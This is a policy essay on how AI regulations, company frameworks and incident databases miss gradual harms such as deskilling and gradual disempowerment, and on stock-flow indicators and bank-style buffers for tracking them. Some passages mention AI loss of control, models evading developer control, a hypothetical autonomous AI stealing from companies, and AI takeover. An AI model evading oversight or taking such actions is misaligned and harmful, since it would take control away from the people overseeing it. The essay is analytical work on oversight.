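A regulator could monitor harms that no single organisation records if it had the information, but the main AI rules in Europe and California mostly require companies to prepare for events and report them. Few of these rules exclude gradual harm outright. It tends to be left out later, when a company chooses which risks to assess or an official needs a date from which to count a deadline.

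### Definitions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk under the Act as the probability of "an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm. This is close to the exposure formula in a register, but it does not mention a triggering event, so a slow harm can count as a risk.

The European Parliament's draft also defined "significant risk" partly by the "duration of its effects", according to the text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The final Article 3 does not define the term. The omission probably matters little for gradual harm, because how long a harm lasts is different from how quickly it develops. An explosion can disable someone for life, while a workforce that lost a skill slowly might relearn it in a few months.

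The Act is narrower about what companies must report. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

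In the cancer screening example, the AI works as intended while the clinicians lose skill, so there is no malfunction and probably no incident. If the AI later failed and the clinicians missed a cancer, the failure might qualify as an incident, since indirect effects count, but the first report would come after their skills had been declining for years.

The Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, those it regulates most strictly, also covers "widespread infringements", according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). These are breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. A widespread infringement can continue for years without any single event marking it. But it has to be unlawful, and an employer does not normally break the law by letting staff lose a skill. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed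 the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026).

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its wording does not require a sudden event. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists both major accidents and negative effects on democratic processes as examples.

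The word "specific" is probably a bigger obstacle to counting deskilling as a systemic risk under the Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But people can lose skills by relying on much simpler tools, such as a program that only marks growths on a colonoscopy video. A company could therefore argue that deskilling is not a systemic risk, however widespread it is. The case for including gradual disempowerment is stronger, because it depends on AI that can replace most human work.

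### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with these rules. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

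Loss of control is narrower than gradual disempowerment. It means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might still be able to switch off any particular model but have little influence over the economy. Harmful manipulation is the most gradual of the four, since the code mentions influence that people may not notice over repeated exchanges. But it has to involve "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so a helpful assistant that leaves its users out of practice would not qualify.

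Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code suggests starting points such as public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. To decide whether a risk is systemic, a company considers three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition, and six contributing ones, including speed. The table applies the six contributing characteristics to gradual disempowerment as its proponents describe it.

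| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable | Yes, because AI must be able to replace people |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise faster than people can respond | No |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other risks or chain reactions | Yes, because each loss of influence makes others harder to resist |
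| Hard to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort or is impossible | Yes, if people cannot regain their influence |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can do disproportionate damage | No, because the harm comes from many ordinary decisions |

A slow risk can therefore have most of these characteristics, and the code sets no minimum number. Companies largely decide for themselves whether to assess such a risk. They have to assess four named risks but may argue that a fifth is not systemic, so they have little reason to add it.

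If the company does add it, the same scoring problems arise. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, and one of the code's examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The code's advice on monitoring suits slow harms better. Its suggestions include collecting feedback from users, talking regularly to the people affected and supporting independent research into a model's effects. A company could use any of these to track skills over several years, although the code does not call for that.

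### California's single incident

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

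California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident". This condition appears in a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill and in the summary of the enacted law in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

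Suppose a model acting without meaningful human oversight steals $20 million from each of 100 companies in separate attacks over a year. The total loss is $2 billion, but each theft is a fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold. Prosecutors might argue that the 100 thefts were one campaign and therefore one incident. They wouldn't need that argument for a single theft of $1.1 billion, which would exceed the threshold on its own.

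Deskilling would still fall outside the definition if the words "single incident" were removed. The definition covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and only when the model has done something on a short list. These acts include helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Goodwin also notes that the law excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It is hard to show that one model contributed materially to a harm with many small causes.

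California's legislators set out to regulate catastrophes, so the law predictably omits slower harms. The omission matters more if companies treat the legal definition as a complete list of what they need to study.

### What AI companies choose to track

AI companies also write their own rules about which dangers to test for before they release a model. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set out five criteria for the capabilities OpenAI tracks under its framework: the risk from a capability should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

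Because the last criterion contains an "or", a slow harm can meet it if nobody can repair the damage. Gradual disempowerment would meet it if people could never recover their influence, though it would also have to be measurable. Deskilling would not meet it if the profession could retrain its members, and it might also fail the "net new" test, because people were losing skills to machines long before AI.

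This is a reasonable way to set priorities. A company cannot undo the release of an engineered virus, but it can respond to a slow and reversible harm once the harm appears. However, a harm can stop being reversible without anyone noticing. In the law firm example, the firms could resume training while they still had senior lawyers with time to teach. The shortage would become much harder to repair as those lawyers retired, but no single retirement would mark the change.

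OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes "Research Categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI invests in understanding these capabilities, so a gradual but severe harm could first be studied under one of these categories.

Other developers' published documents show a similar emphasis. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and other documentation from 2022 to 2025 on seven series of models, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models. They counted a threat if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and weapons and cybersecurity received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received much less attention than any of these. The search relied on keywords, as did their search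 of conference papers, and it would also have missed companies' internal work.

### Why researchers neglect deskilling

The imbalance persisted in academic research as the field grew. Chalkidis and Søgaard estimate that leading technical AI conferences published about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. They found ten papers in 2025 on threats to cognition and mental health, or about one for every 200 on safety. They saw similar trends at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that welcomes critical work on AI.

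They propose five reasons, which they admit rest heavily on their own perception. Companies have to obey the law, so they prioritize harms that it already covers. They also have a commercial interest in preventing harms that would drive customers away, such as false or offensive answers. An offensive answer is easy to identify, while a decline in someone's thinking is hard to detect early. Researchers prefer problems they can make quick progress on. Academics often follow the industry's agenda, partly because companies have the money, computers and staff.

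If the first and last reasons are right, law and research could reinforce each other's gaps. Companies would test for the harms named in law, and academics would study what companies test for. Legislators drafting the next law would then have the most evidence about those same harms.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found only one exception among current AI policies, a set of recent Chinese rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. These rules provide for mental risk assessments, time limits and reminders to users, though their exact scope is unclear. The EU AI Act mentions skills in its definition of "AI literacy", but that definition concerns the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. A clinician could be highly literate in this sense and still unable to read a scan without AI.

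### How incident databases admit entries

An incident database collects cases in which AI has failed or caused harm. In the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, contributors submit reports, and volunteer editors review them and group media coverage of the same case into one incident. In one early entry, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A harm is normally included only if a journalist covers it and a contributor then submits it.

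*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared this database with what developers and researchers worry about. The study began with about 460,000 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained nothing substantive. The rest mentioned risks 37,401 times. Removing duplicates and merging similar entries left 2,863 different risks.

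The comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, including repeats, because the same risk can also appear several times in the other sources. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The incident database contained 869 incidents in January 2025. The table shows five of the seven categories.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
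|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The last two categories, where most gradual and structural harms would belong, make up a quarter of the researchers' risks but only 6% of the incidents. Most of the developers' mentions concerned bias, toxic content and technical failures. The developers' column partly reflects copying, though, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others.

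The smallest figures are also the least certain. Two per cent of 869 incidents is about 17, so a few misclassified incidents could change the figure considerably. Rao and colleagues sorted the incidents using a language model, GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels on the researchers' risks 83% of the time in a separate check.

The 2% figure also depends on a taxonomy that defines human agency fairly narrowly. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier classification of the same database by Velázquez and colleagues, which used a taxonomy from Google DeepMind and found that harms to "human autonomy and integrity" were among the most frequent. That category probably includes cases of manipulation that the taxonomy behind the 2% figure counts as malicious use.

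### Rare harms or unrecorded ones

Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' concern as forward-looking. They draw on Velázquez and colleagues to argue that systemic harms take longer to appear and are less likely to reach the news because their effects are slow and hard to trace. This explanation is plausible, but the figures would be the same if such harms were rare. A researcher can add a risk to a framework without showing that it has hurt anyone, and later frameworks may repeat it.

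A simple calculation shows how little the database can settle. Let k be the chance that a harm to human agency enters the database, relative to the chance for other harms. If such harms make up 2% of the entries, their share of all harms is:

true share = (0.02 ÷ k) ÷ (0.02 ÷ k + 0.98)

If these harms are as likely to be recorded as others, their true share is 2%. If they are a tenth as likely, it is 17%, and if they are a hundredth as likely, it is 67%. Finding out how likely they are to be recorded would require measuring them in another way and checking how many had reached the database, because even a more careful count of the entries would not show what is missing.

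The colonoscopy research suggests that k could be very low for deskilling. If the decline in the Polish study was real, nobody could identify the patients whose growths the doctors missed, so none of their cases could have become a separate entry. An editor might create one entry from news coverage of the study, but only because researchers had measured the decline. Researchers found no such decline in Norway and Japan, where an empty database would have been accurate, so an absence of entries is compatible with both results.

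### The case for event-based rules

A great advantage of rules about events is that officials can enforce them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives a company two days to file a first report if its model has been involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, so an official can check compliance by comparing that date with the date of the report.

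Deskilling has no comparable starting point. In the screening example, skill fell below 95 in the third quarter, but the managers chose that threshold themselves. The code lets companies give approximate start and end dates for an incident, but they must still describe the chain of events that led to it and, in a later report, its root cause.

It is also easier to prove what caused an event than what caused a gradual harm. After a cyberattack, investigators can examine records of what the model did. Researchers may continue to disagree about what caused a decline in skill. If a regulator had fined the supplier of a colonoscopy system based on the Polish study, the supplier could soon have cited the Norwegian and Japanese results in its defence.

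Incident records can also be used to correct experts' judgments. Rao and colleagues found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents they examined, and concluded that both developers and researchers had paid too little attention to these harms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same database to study how AI causes harm and found that harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve single-purpose systems. This is a reason to doubt rules that apply only to the most advanced models, including the EU's rules on systemic risk. CSET also argues that incident reporting helps people learn about new dangers faster.

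These are good reasons to keep event-based rules, but they don't show that such rules are sufficient. A legislature could also require organizations to measure gradual harms. For example, a law could require hospitals to test how well clinicians perform without AI before adopting a system and once a year afterwards. An official could check that a hospital had run the test as easily as they could check that it had reported an outage, and nobody would need to prove that AI had caused a decline. Hospitals might train clinicians only to pass the test, which would be another case of Paz's "compliance without control".

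### Assessing long sequences of use

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. A failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and assign to a team, so it fits into an organisation's existing work. Li and colleagues most want developers to avoid concluding that a system is safe for prolonged use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable.

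Li and colleagues propose that developers test whole sequences of conversations. A tester could vary the order in which a user discloses personal details, the pauses between sessions and the assistant's memory settings. The tester would then check whether the assistant became more certain about a question that remained unresolved, or reused a weakness it had inferred in another context. Simulated users can help find such patterns, but only studies of real people can show whether people are harmed. Li and colleagues also want users to be able to report a sequence without identifying one offending sentence. An incident database could adopt this idea by accepting entries that describe a pattern over several months.

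There is still little evidence about long sequences of conversations. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. They also report that the updated version of OpenAI and MIT's four-week ChatGPT trial found no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

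The main objection is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the amount of evidence should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a permanent personal adviser. They also acknowledge a privacy risk, because a company can detect a harmful pattern only by examining a sensitive history. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, with users' consent, and keeping it for a limited time.

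Their method suits harms that develop between a person and an assistant. It would be less useful for the law firms, where every conversation might show a lawyer getting a good draft quickly. Even a complete set of these conversations would not show how many juniors the profession was training or how many experienced lawyers were about to retire.

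## Tracking stocks and flows instead of events

The managers in the screening example saw every quarterly loss but never added the losses up. System dynamics is a method for doing this. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1950s to study companies, and Donella Meadows and others later used it to model world population and resources. A modeller chooses a stock, lists the flows that fill or drain it, and writes an equation for each flow:

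stock at the end = stock at the start + inflow − outflow

A bathtub is the usual illustration of stocks and flows. If water drains faster than it runs in, the level falls, and it keeps falling even while someone slowly opens the tap, until the two flows are equal. A modeller of gradual harm can similarly estimate how much of the stock is left, how fast it is changing and where it will settle, without specifying a triggering event or its probability.

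### An equation for unaided skill

Let S be the clinicians' unaided skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and let a be the share of their sessions that use AI. Suppose that sessions with AI erode skill by up to 2% a quarter, and that sessions without it close up to 10% of the gap between current skill and 100:

new S = S − 0.02 × a × S + 0.10 × (1 − a) × (100 − S)

Both rates are invented, so the results show how such a system behaves and do not forecast what will happen in any hospital. With a = 1, the equation gives the 2% decline in the original example.

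Skill stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

0.02 × a × S = 0.10 × (1 − a) × (100 − S)

Solving for S gives the long-run level:

S = 500 × (1 − a) ÷ (5 − 4a)

| Share of sessions with AI | Skill after three years, starting from 100 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78 | 0 |
| 80% | 84 | 56 |
| 50% | 91 | 83 |
| 20% | 97 | 95 |

After three years, a service that uses AI in every session is only about 6 points behind one that uses it in 80% of sessions, but in the long run the gap is 56 points. It is therefore hard to predict long-run skill from early results without also estimating the flows.

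Rebuilding is slow. Suppose skill has fallen to 85 and the service stops using AI altogether to get back to 95. The gap to 100 has to shrink from 15 points to 5, and it shrinks by 10% a quarter:

15 × 0.9ⁿ = 5, so n ≈ 10.4

The recovery takes more than two and a half years. With AI in every session, the fall from 95 to 85 would have taken only five and a half quarters. Cutting AI use to half of sessions would not rebuild any skill, because skill would eventually settle at 83. With AI in a fifth of sessions, skill would take almost 11 years to reach 95.

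Average skill also depends on how a service divides AI use among its clinicians. It settles at 83 if every clinician uses AI in half of their sessions, but at 50 if half the clinicians always use AI and the others never do, although total use is the same. In the second case, the service would still have experts to call on during an outage, so its managers need to see the spread of scores as well as the average.

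### What published models add

Several researchers have published similar equations. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people learn and forget at the same rate. In the screening service, this assumption would lower the long-run skill level from 56 to 20 when 80% of sessions use AI. The figure of 56 depends on the invented assumption that people learn five times faster than they forget.

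The 2% loss rate may also be far too low. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research in which unused cognitive skills halve within weeks or months, but at 2% a quarter, halving takes more than eight years. The colonoscopy studies don't settle the rate. If the whole Polish decline was lost skill, the loss rate in the equation would have to be about 40% a quarter, since the doctors used AI in roughly half of their examinations. The Norwegian and Japanese results are compatible with a rate of zero.

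*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to estimate forgetting rates from data in four fields, including the Polish study. Adjusting a single rate can always match a single measurement, and the paper acknowledges that such an estimate has "zero degrees of freedom". Its evidence is that the same equations work in all four fields, which is weak support when the rate can differ in each. Mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of school students, fell less over two decades than the model predicted. The paper treats this as confirmation that calculators do little harm, but the model is hard to test if wrong predictions count as support for it.

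In these models, people also decide whether to use AI by watching how well others do with it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows how this could lock a population into using AI. A population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than their unaided work. Once everyone has lost their skill, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 32% of the value of an expert's unaided work, for one choice of parameters. A period of low prices could therefore lead people to rely on AI and keep relying on it after prices rose again.

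The point of return in Lambiotte's model depends on how fast people relearn but not on how fast they forget. This is a good reason to measure rebuilding time separately from the rate of decline. In the model, AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. That assumption would be wrong for jobs in which experts get much more out of AI than beginners do.

Better AI can make the problem worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that as a system becomes more reliable, people need their own skill less often and get fewer chances to practise it. In a register, the likelihood of an outage would fall while its impact rose. However, the paper assumes that workers who are already at least as good as the AI keep their skill, so a service staffed by such experts would lose none. The screening equation assumes that these experts lose skill too, and existing studies of experienced doctors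 do not settle which assumption is right.

### How people misread accumulations

Managers who have the right figures may still misunderstand them. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. All had taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

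The store was fullest in minute 13, when departures began to exceed arrivals. The most common wrong answer was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues call this the "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock rises and falls in the same pattern as its flows.

The researchers tried to remove the error by using simpler graphs, tables, or a bathtub in place of the store, and by letting people leave early once they answered correctly. None of these reliably helped. In one exercise, a store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. Asked to write down how many people were inside after each minute, 18 of 37 undergraduates got it wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5 for every minute instead of 5, 10, 15 and so on.

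Later research suggests that presentation matters more than these results imply. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, about 80% solved such problems when they were presented purely verbally. In an earlier written version by Cronin and colleagues, which listed the numbers for each minute, fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about the stock correctly. Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, tested 202 students and found the error less common in problems about debt than in problems about carbon dioxide.

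Recruitment figures could hide a profession's decline. Suppose 2,000 lawyers are in practice and 100 leave every year. Firms cut hiring from 100 a year to 60, then raise it to 80 after five years. A chart of hiring would show a recovery, but the number of lawyers would fall from 2,000 to 1,800 in the first five years and to 1,700 in the next five. A chart of the stock, meaning the number of lawyers in practice, would be much harder to misread.

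Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) offers some evidence of such a change. In interviews, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is harder to record as an event because, unlike most rounds of layoffs, a vacancy that nobody advertises has no date or headline. The companies are all customers of one AI developer, so they do not represent employers in general.

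### Four indicators for each stock

An organisation can apply the model using four numbers. The level is how much of the stock remains, and the net flow is how fast it is changing. The floor is the lowest level the organisation will accept. The rebuilding time is how long it would take to get back above the floor after falling to a given level below it. The table lists suggested ways to measure these numbers for three stocks.

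| Indicator | Unaided skill | Independence from a supplier | Human influence in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Score on a fixed test without AI | Share of essential work that continues with the supplier's system switched off | Share of deliberately planted errors that officials catch and reverse |
| Net flow | Change in the score over a year | Change in that share between drills | Change in that share over a year |
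| Floor | Lowest score at which staff could cope with an outage | Work that must never stop | Lowest share at which people still have a real check on the system |
| Rebuilding time | Time to retrain or recruit | Time to move to another supplier or to manual work | Time to restore staff who can make the decisions themselves |

The organisation has to act before the stock reaches the floor. Suppose the screening service sets its floor at 80 and would need a year to change its rota. With skill falling by 2% a quarter, the service should start when the index reaches about 87, since four more quarters of decline would bring it to 80. An organisation that takes longer to make changes would need to start earlier.

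Choosing which stock to track is partly a judgement about what matters. A hospital that tests only whether clinicians notice abnormalities would miss a decline in their ability to tell dangerous growths from harmless ones. Adding tests would help, but would take clinicians' time away from patients.

Many organisations adopted AI without testing their staff first, so they have no baseline. A screening service could recover part of one by giving current clinicians archived scans that their predecessors read before it adopted AI, then comparing the two sets of answers. This works less well for skills that leave no record, such as moving a camera through the bowel. An organisation that cannot recover a baseline can still measure the trend from now on, but it will not know how much skill it has already lost.

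Staff can also manipulate a target. If a hospital requires a fifth of sessions to be unaided, managers might assign the easiest patients to those sessions, or clinicians might check the AI's answer before recording their own. A score on an unseen test is harder to manipulate than a count of sessions, because it measures the stock of skill rather than the activity meant to maintain it.

### Usage indices

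AI companies already publish figures on how people use their products. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary conversations. About two-thirds of the difference came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks. To write a blog post, for example, people typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude in an ordinary conversation but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

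These figures cover only the sessions in which people use Claude, so they don't give a, the share of work done with AI. A lawyer with 20 sessions a week might do five other tasks unaided, or a hundred. The index doesn't measure S either. Anthropic linked the data to a survey of about 9,700 users and found that those who delegated most felt their skills were growing in value. But a skill can seem more valuable to someone who is getting worse at it, and 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

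Changes in method also make trends hard to follow. In an earlier edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business customers' uses of Claude through its API as automation. The share later fell sharply, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that this reflected a change in how workflows were classified. The June 2026 edition then replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling. To detect a slow decline, an index needs to keep the same method for years or run the old and new methods side by side for a period.

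*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, raises a more basic objection. If AI writes all of a company's code, the company's programmers are not necessarily disempowered and may be able to build things they could not before. The same objection applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government.

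Comparing what AI produces with what people can check is more informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output more than doubled, they could not read it all. Employees already build tools to monitor the agents, which saves time but makes their oversight depend on those tools.

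### Democracy indices

Political scientists have much longer records of a slowly changing stock. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, with data going back to 1789. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports the level of democracy with confidence intervals and counts the countries moving in each direction. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

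The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%. The fall has been statistically significant only since 2020, so even a large, well-funded project needed about eight years to distinguish it from noise. The result also depends on which stock is measured. Counting each country equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, but weighting countries by population puts it back to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues recalculate the whole dataset every year, so readers should take trends from a single edition rather than compare scores across editions.

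None of this decline can simply be attributed to AI, because the population-weighted score has been falling since 2003, long before chatbots. Researchers could look for an effect of AI by comparing similar institutions that adopted it at different times. But a government does not have to wait for the result, because a parliament that is losing its ability to check ministers needs attention whatever the cause.

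A single score can also hide a decline in one part of a system. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral measures remained stable. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) therefore avoids an overall score. The organisation publishes 30 separate indices for 174 countries, including one for how well parliaments can oversee the executive. This index could be a useful baseline for human influence, but it was designed to track power among human institutions. Its score might not change if members of parliament began to rely on AI for every question they asked.

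A 2026 pilot index scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic decline that AI amplifies. It combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 on the general health of democracy. Denmark scores highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, and the top ten are all liberal democracies, so the ranking may largely reflect how democratic countries already were. New Zealand drops from 10th to 19th under a different kind of average. Because the index estimates vulnerability, it is more like the exposure column of a register than a measure of influence already lost. If repeated for several years with the same method, it could at least show a trend.

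### Measuring who still decides

A national index is too coarse to show whether people still control a particular office. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking the size of the smallest "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and how many of their members are human.

Suppose a five-member panel decides by majority, so any three members can settle a case. If AI systems take two of the seats, every group of three still includes at least one person. If they take a third seat, the three systems can outvote the two people. Each replacement removes one person, but only the third allows AI to decide alone. An institution could require at least one person in every group that can settle a case.

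Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, regular monitoring, and checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. These correspond closely to a floor, a net flow and a rebuilding time. Moon and Boudreaux also describe a loss of influence that would not show up in a count of seats held by humans, in which AI chooses the options that people vote on. For example, a panel of five humans has little influence if a system has already removed every option they would have preferred.

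In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decisions.

Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. If officials reject 5% of a system's recommendations one year and 1% the next, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading them. The post on measuring disempowerment suggests distinguishing the two by sending officials cases they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. The same test would expose an institution that met a minimum for human participation by employing somebody to sign whatever the system produced.

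A reply to the post points out that such tests tend to cover the mistakes their designers expect. The tests may also miss the pressures that stop officials from acting on what they notice, such as fear of legal liability. An official who catches every planted error in a test might still approve a real error if rejecting it meant taking personal responsibility for the delay.

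## What financial supervision offers: indicators tied to action

An organisation can measure a decline correctly and still do nothing about it, as the managers of the screening service did. Bank supervisors had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In several countries, lending had grown faster than the economy for years. This was visible in published statistics, but nobody was obliged to respond. After the crisis, supervisors agreed on a rule that converts one slow-moving measurement into a suggested requirement for every bank lending in a country.

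### From single banks to the whole system

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs its losses. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. They paid less attention to how banks can harm one another by acting prudently.

Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and capital of £5 billion, and wants to keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If it loses £1 billion, its remaining £4 billion of capital supports only £80 billion of assets, so it has to shed £19 billion. One bank can do this easily, but if 20 such banks do it at once, they have to shed £380 billion and there are few buyers. Prices fall, causing new losses at every bank, and businesses struggle to borrow. The law firms that stopped training juniors were in a similar position, because each firm's decision was sensible for that firm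 but most of the harm fell on the others.

Governments responded by giving some authorities responsibility for the financial system as a whole. They set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial authorities internationally, and the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a "countercyclical" capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up when lending grows too fast and can use when the financial system is under stress. According to the Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the aim is to ensure that banks together have enough capital to keep lending through a crisis, as well as to keep individual banks solvent.

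### The credit-to-GDP gap

To decide how large the buffer should be, an authority starts by comparing private debt with the size of the economy:

ratio = credit to households and non-financial companies ÷ GDP × 100

Credit includes bonds and loans from lenders other than banks, so the financial industry cannot lower the ratio by moving loans out of the banks. The authority then subtracts the ratio's long-run trend:

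gap = ratio − trend

The trend comes from a standard statistical tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which draws the line that minimises:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part of this expression keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it smooth. A larger λ (lambda) makes the trend smoother. Economists who study ordinary business cycles with quarterly data usually set λ at 1,600, but the Basel Committee uses 400,000 because credit booms last much longer. The filter is "one-sided", so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

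Finally, the authority converts the gap into a buffer, expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The guide is zero for a gap of 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% for a gap of 10 or more. Between those limits it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

For a gap of 6, the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. The table applies the formula to the Basel Committee's figures for the United Kingdom, although the rule did not exist at the time.

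| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have started to rise three years before the British crisis, which the Basel Committee dates to the third quarter of 2007. But banks may get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. If the authority had announced the full 2.5% as soon as the gap reached 10, with a year's notice, the requirement would have taken effect in the quarter the crisis began.

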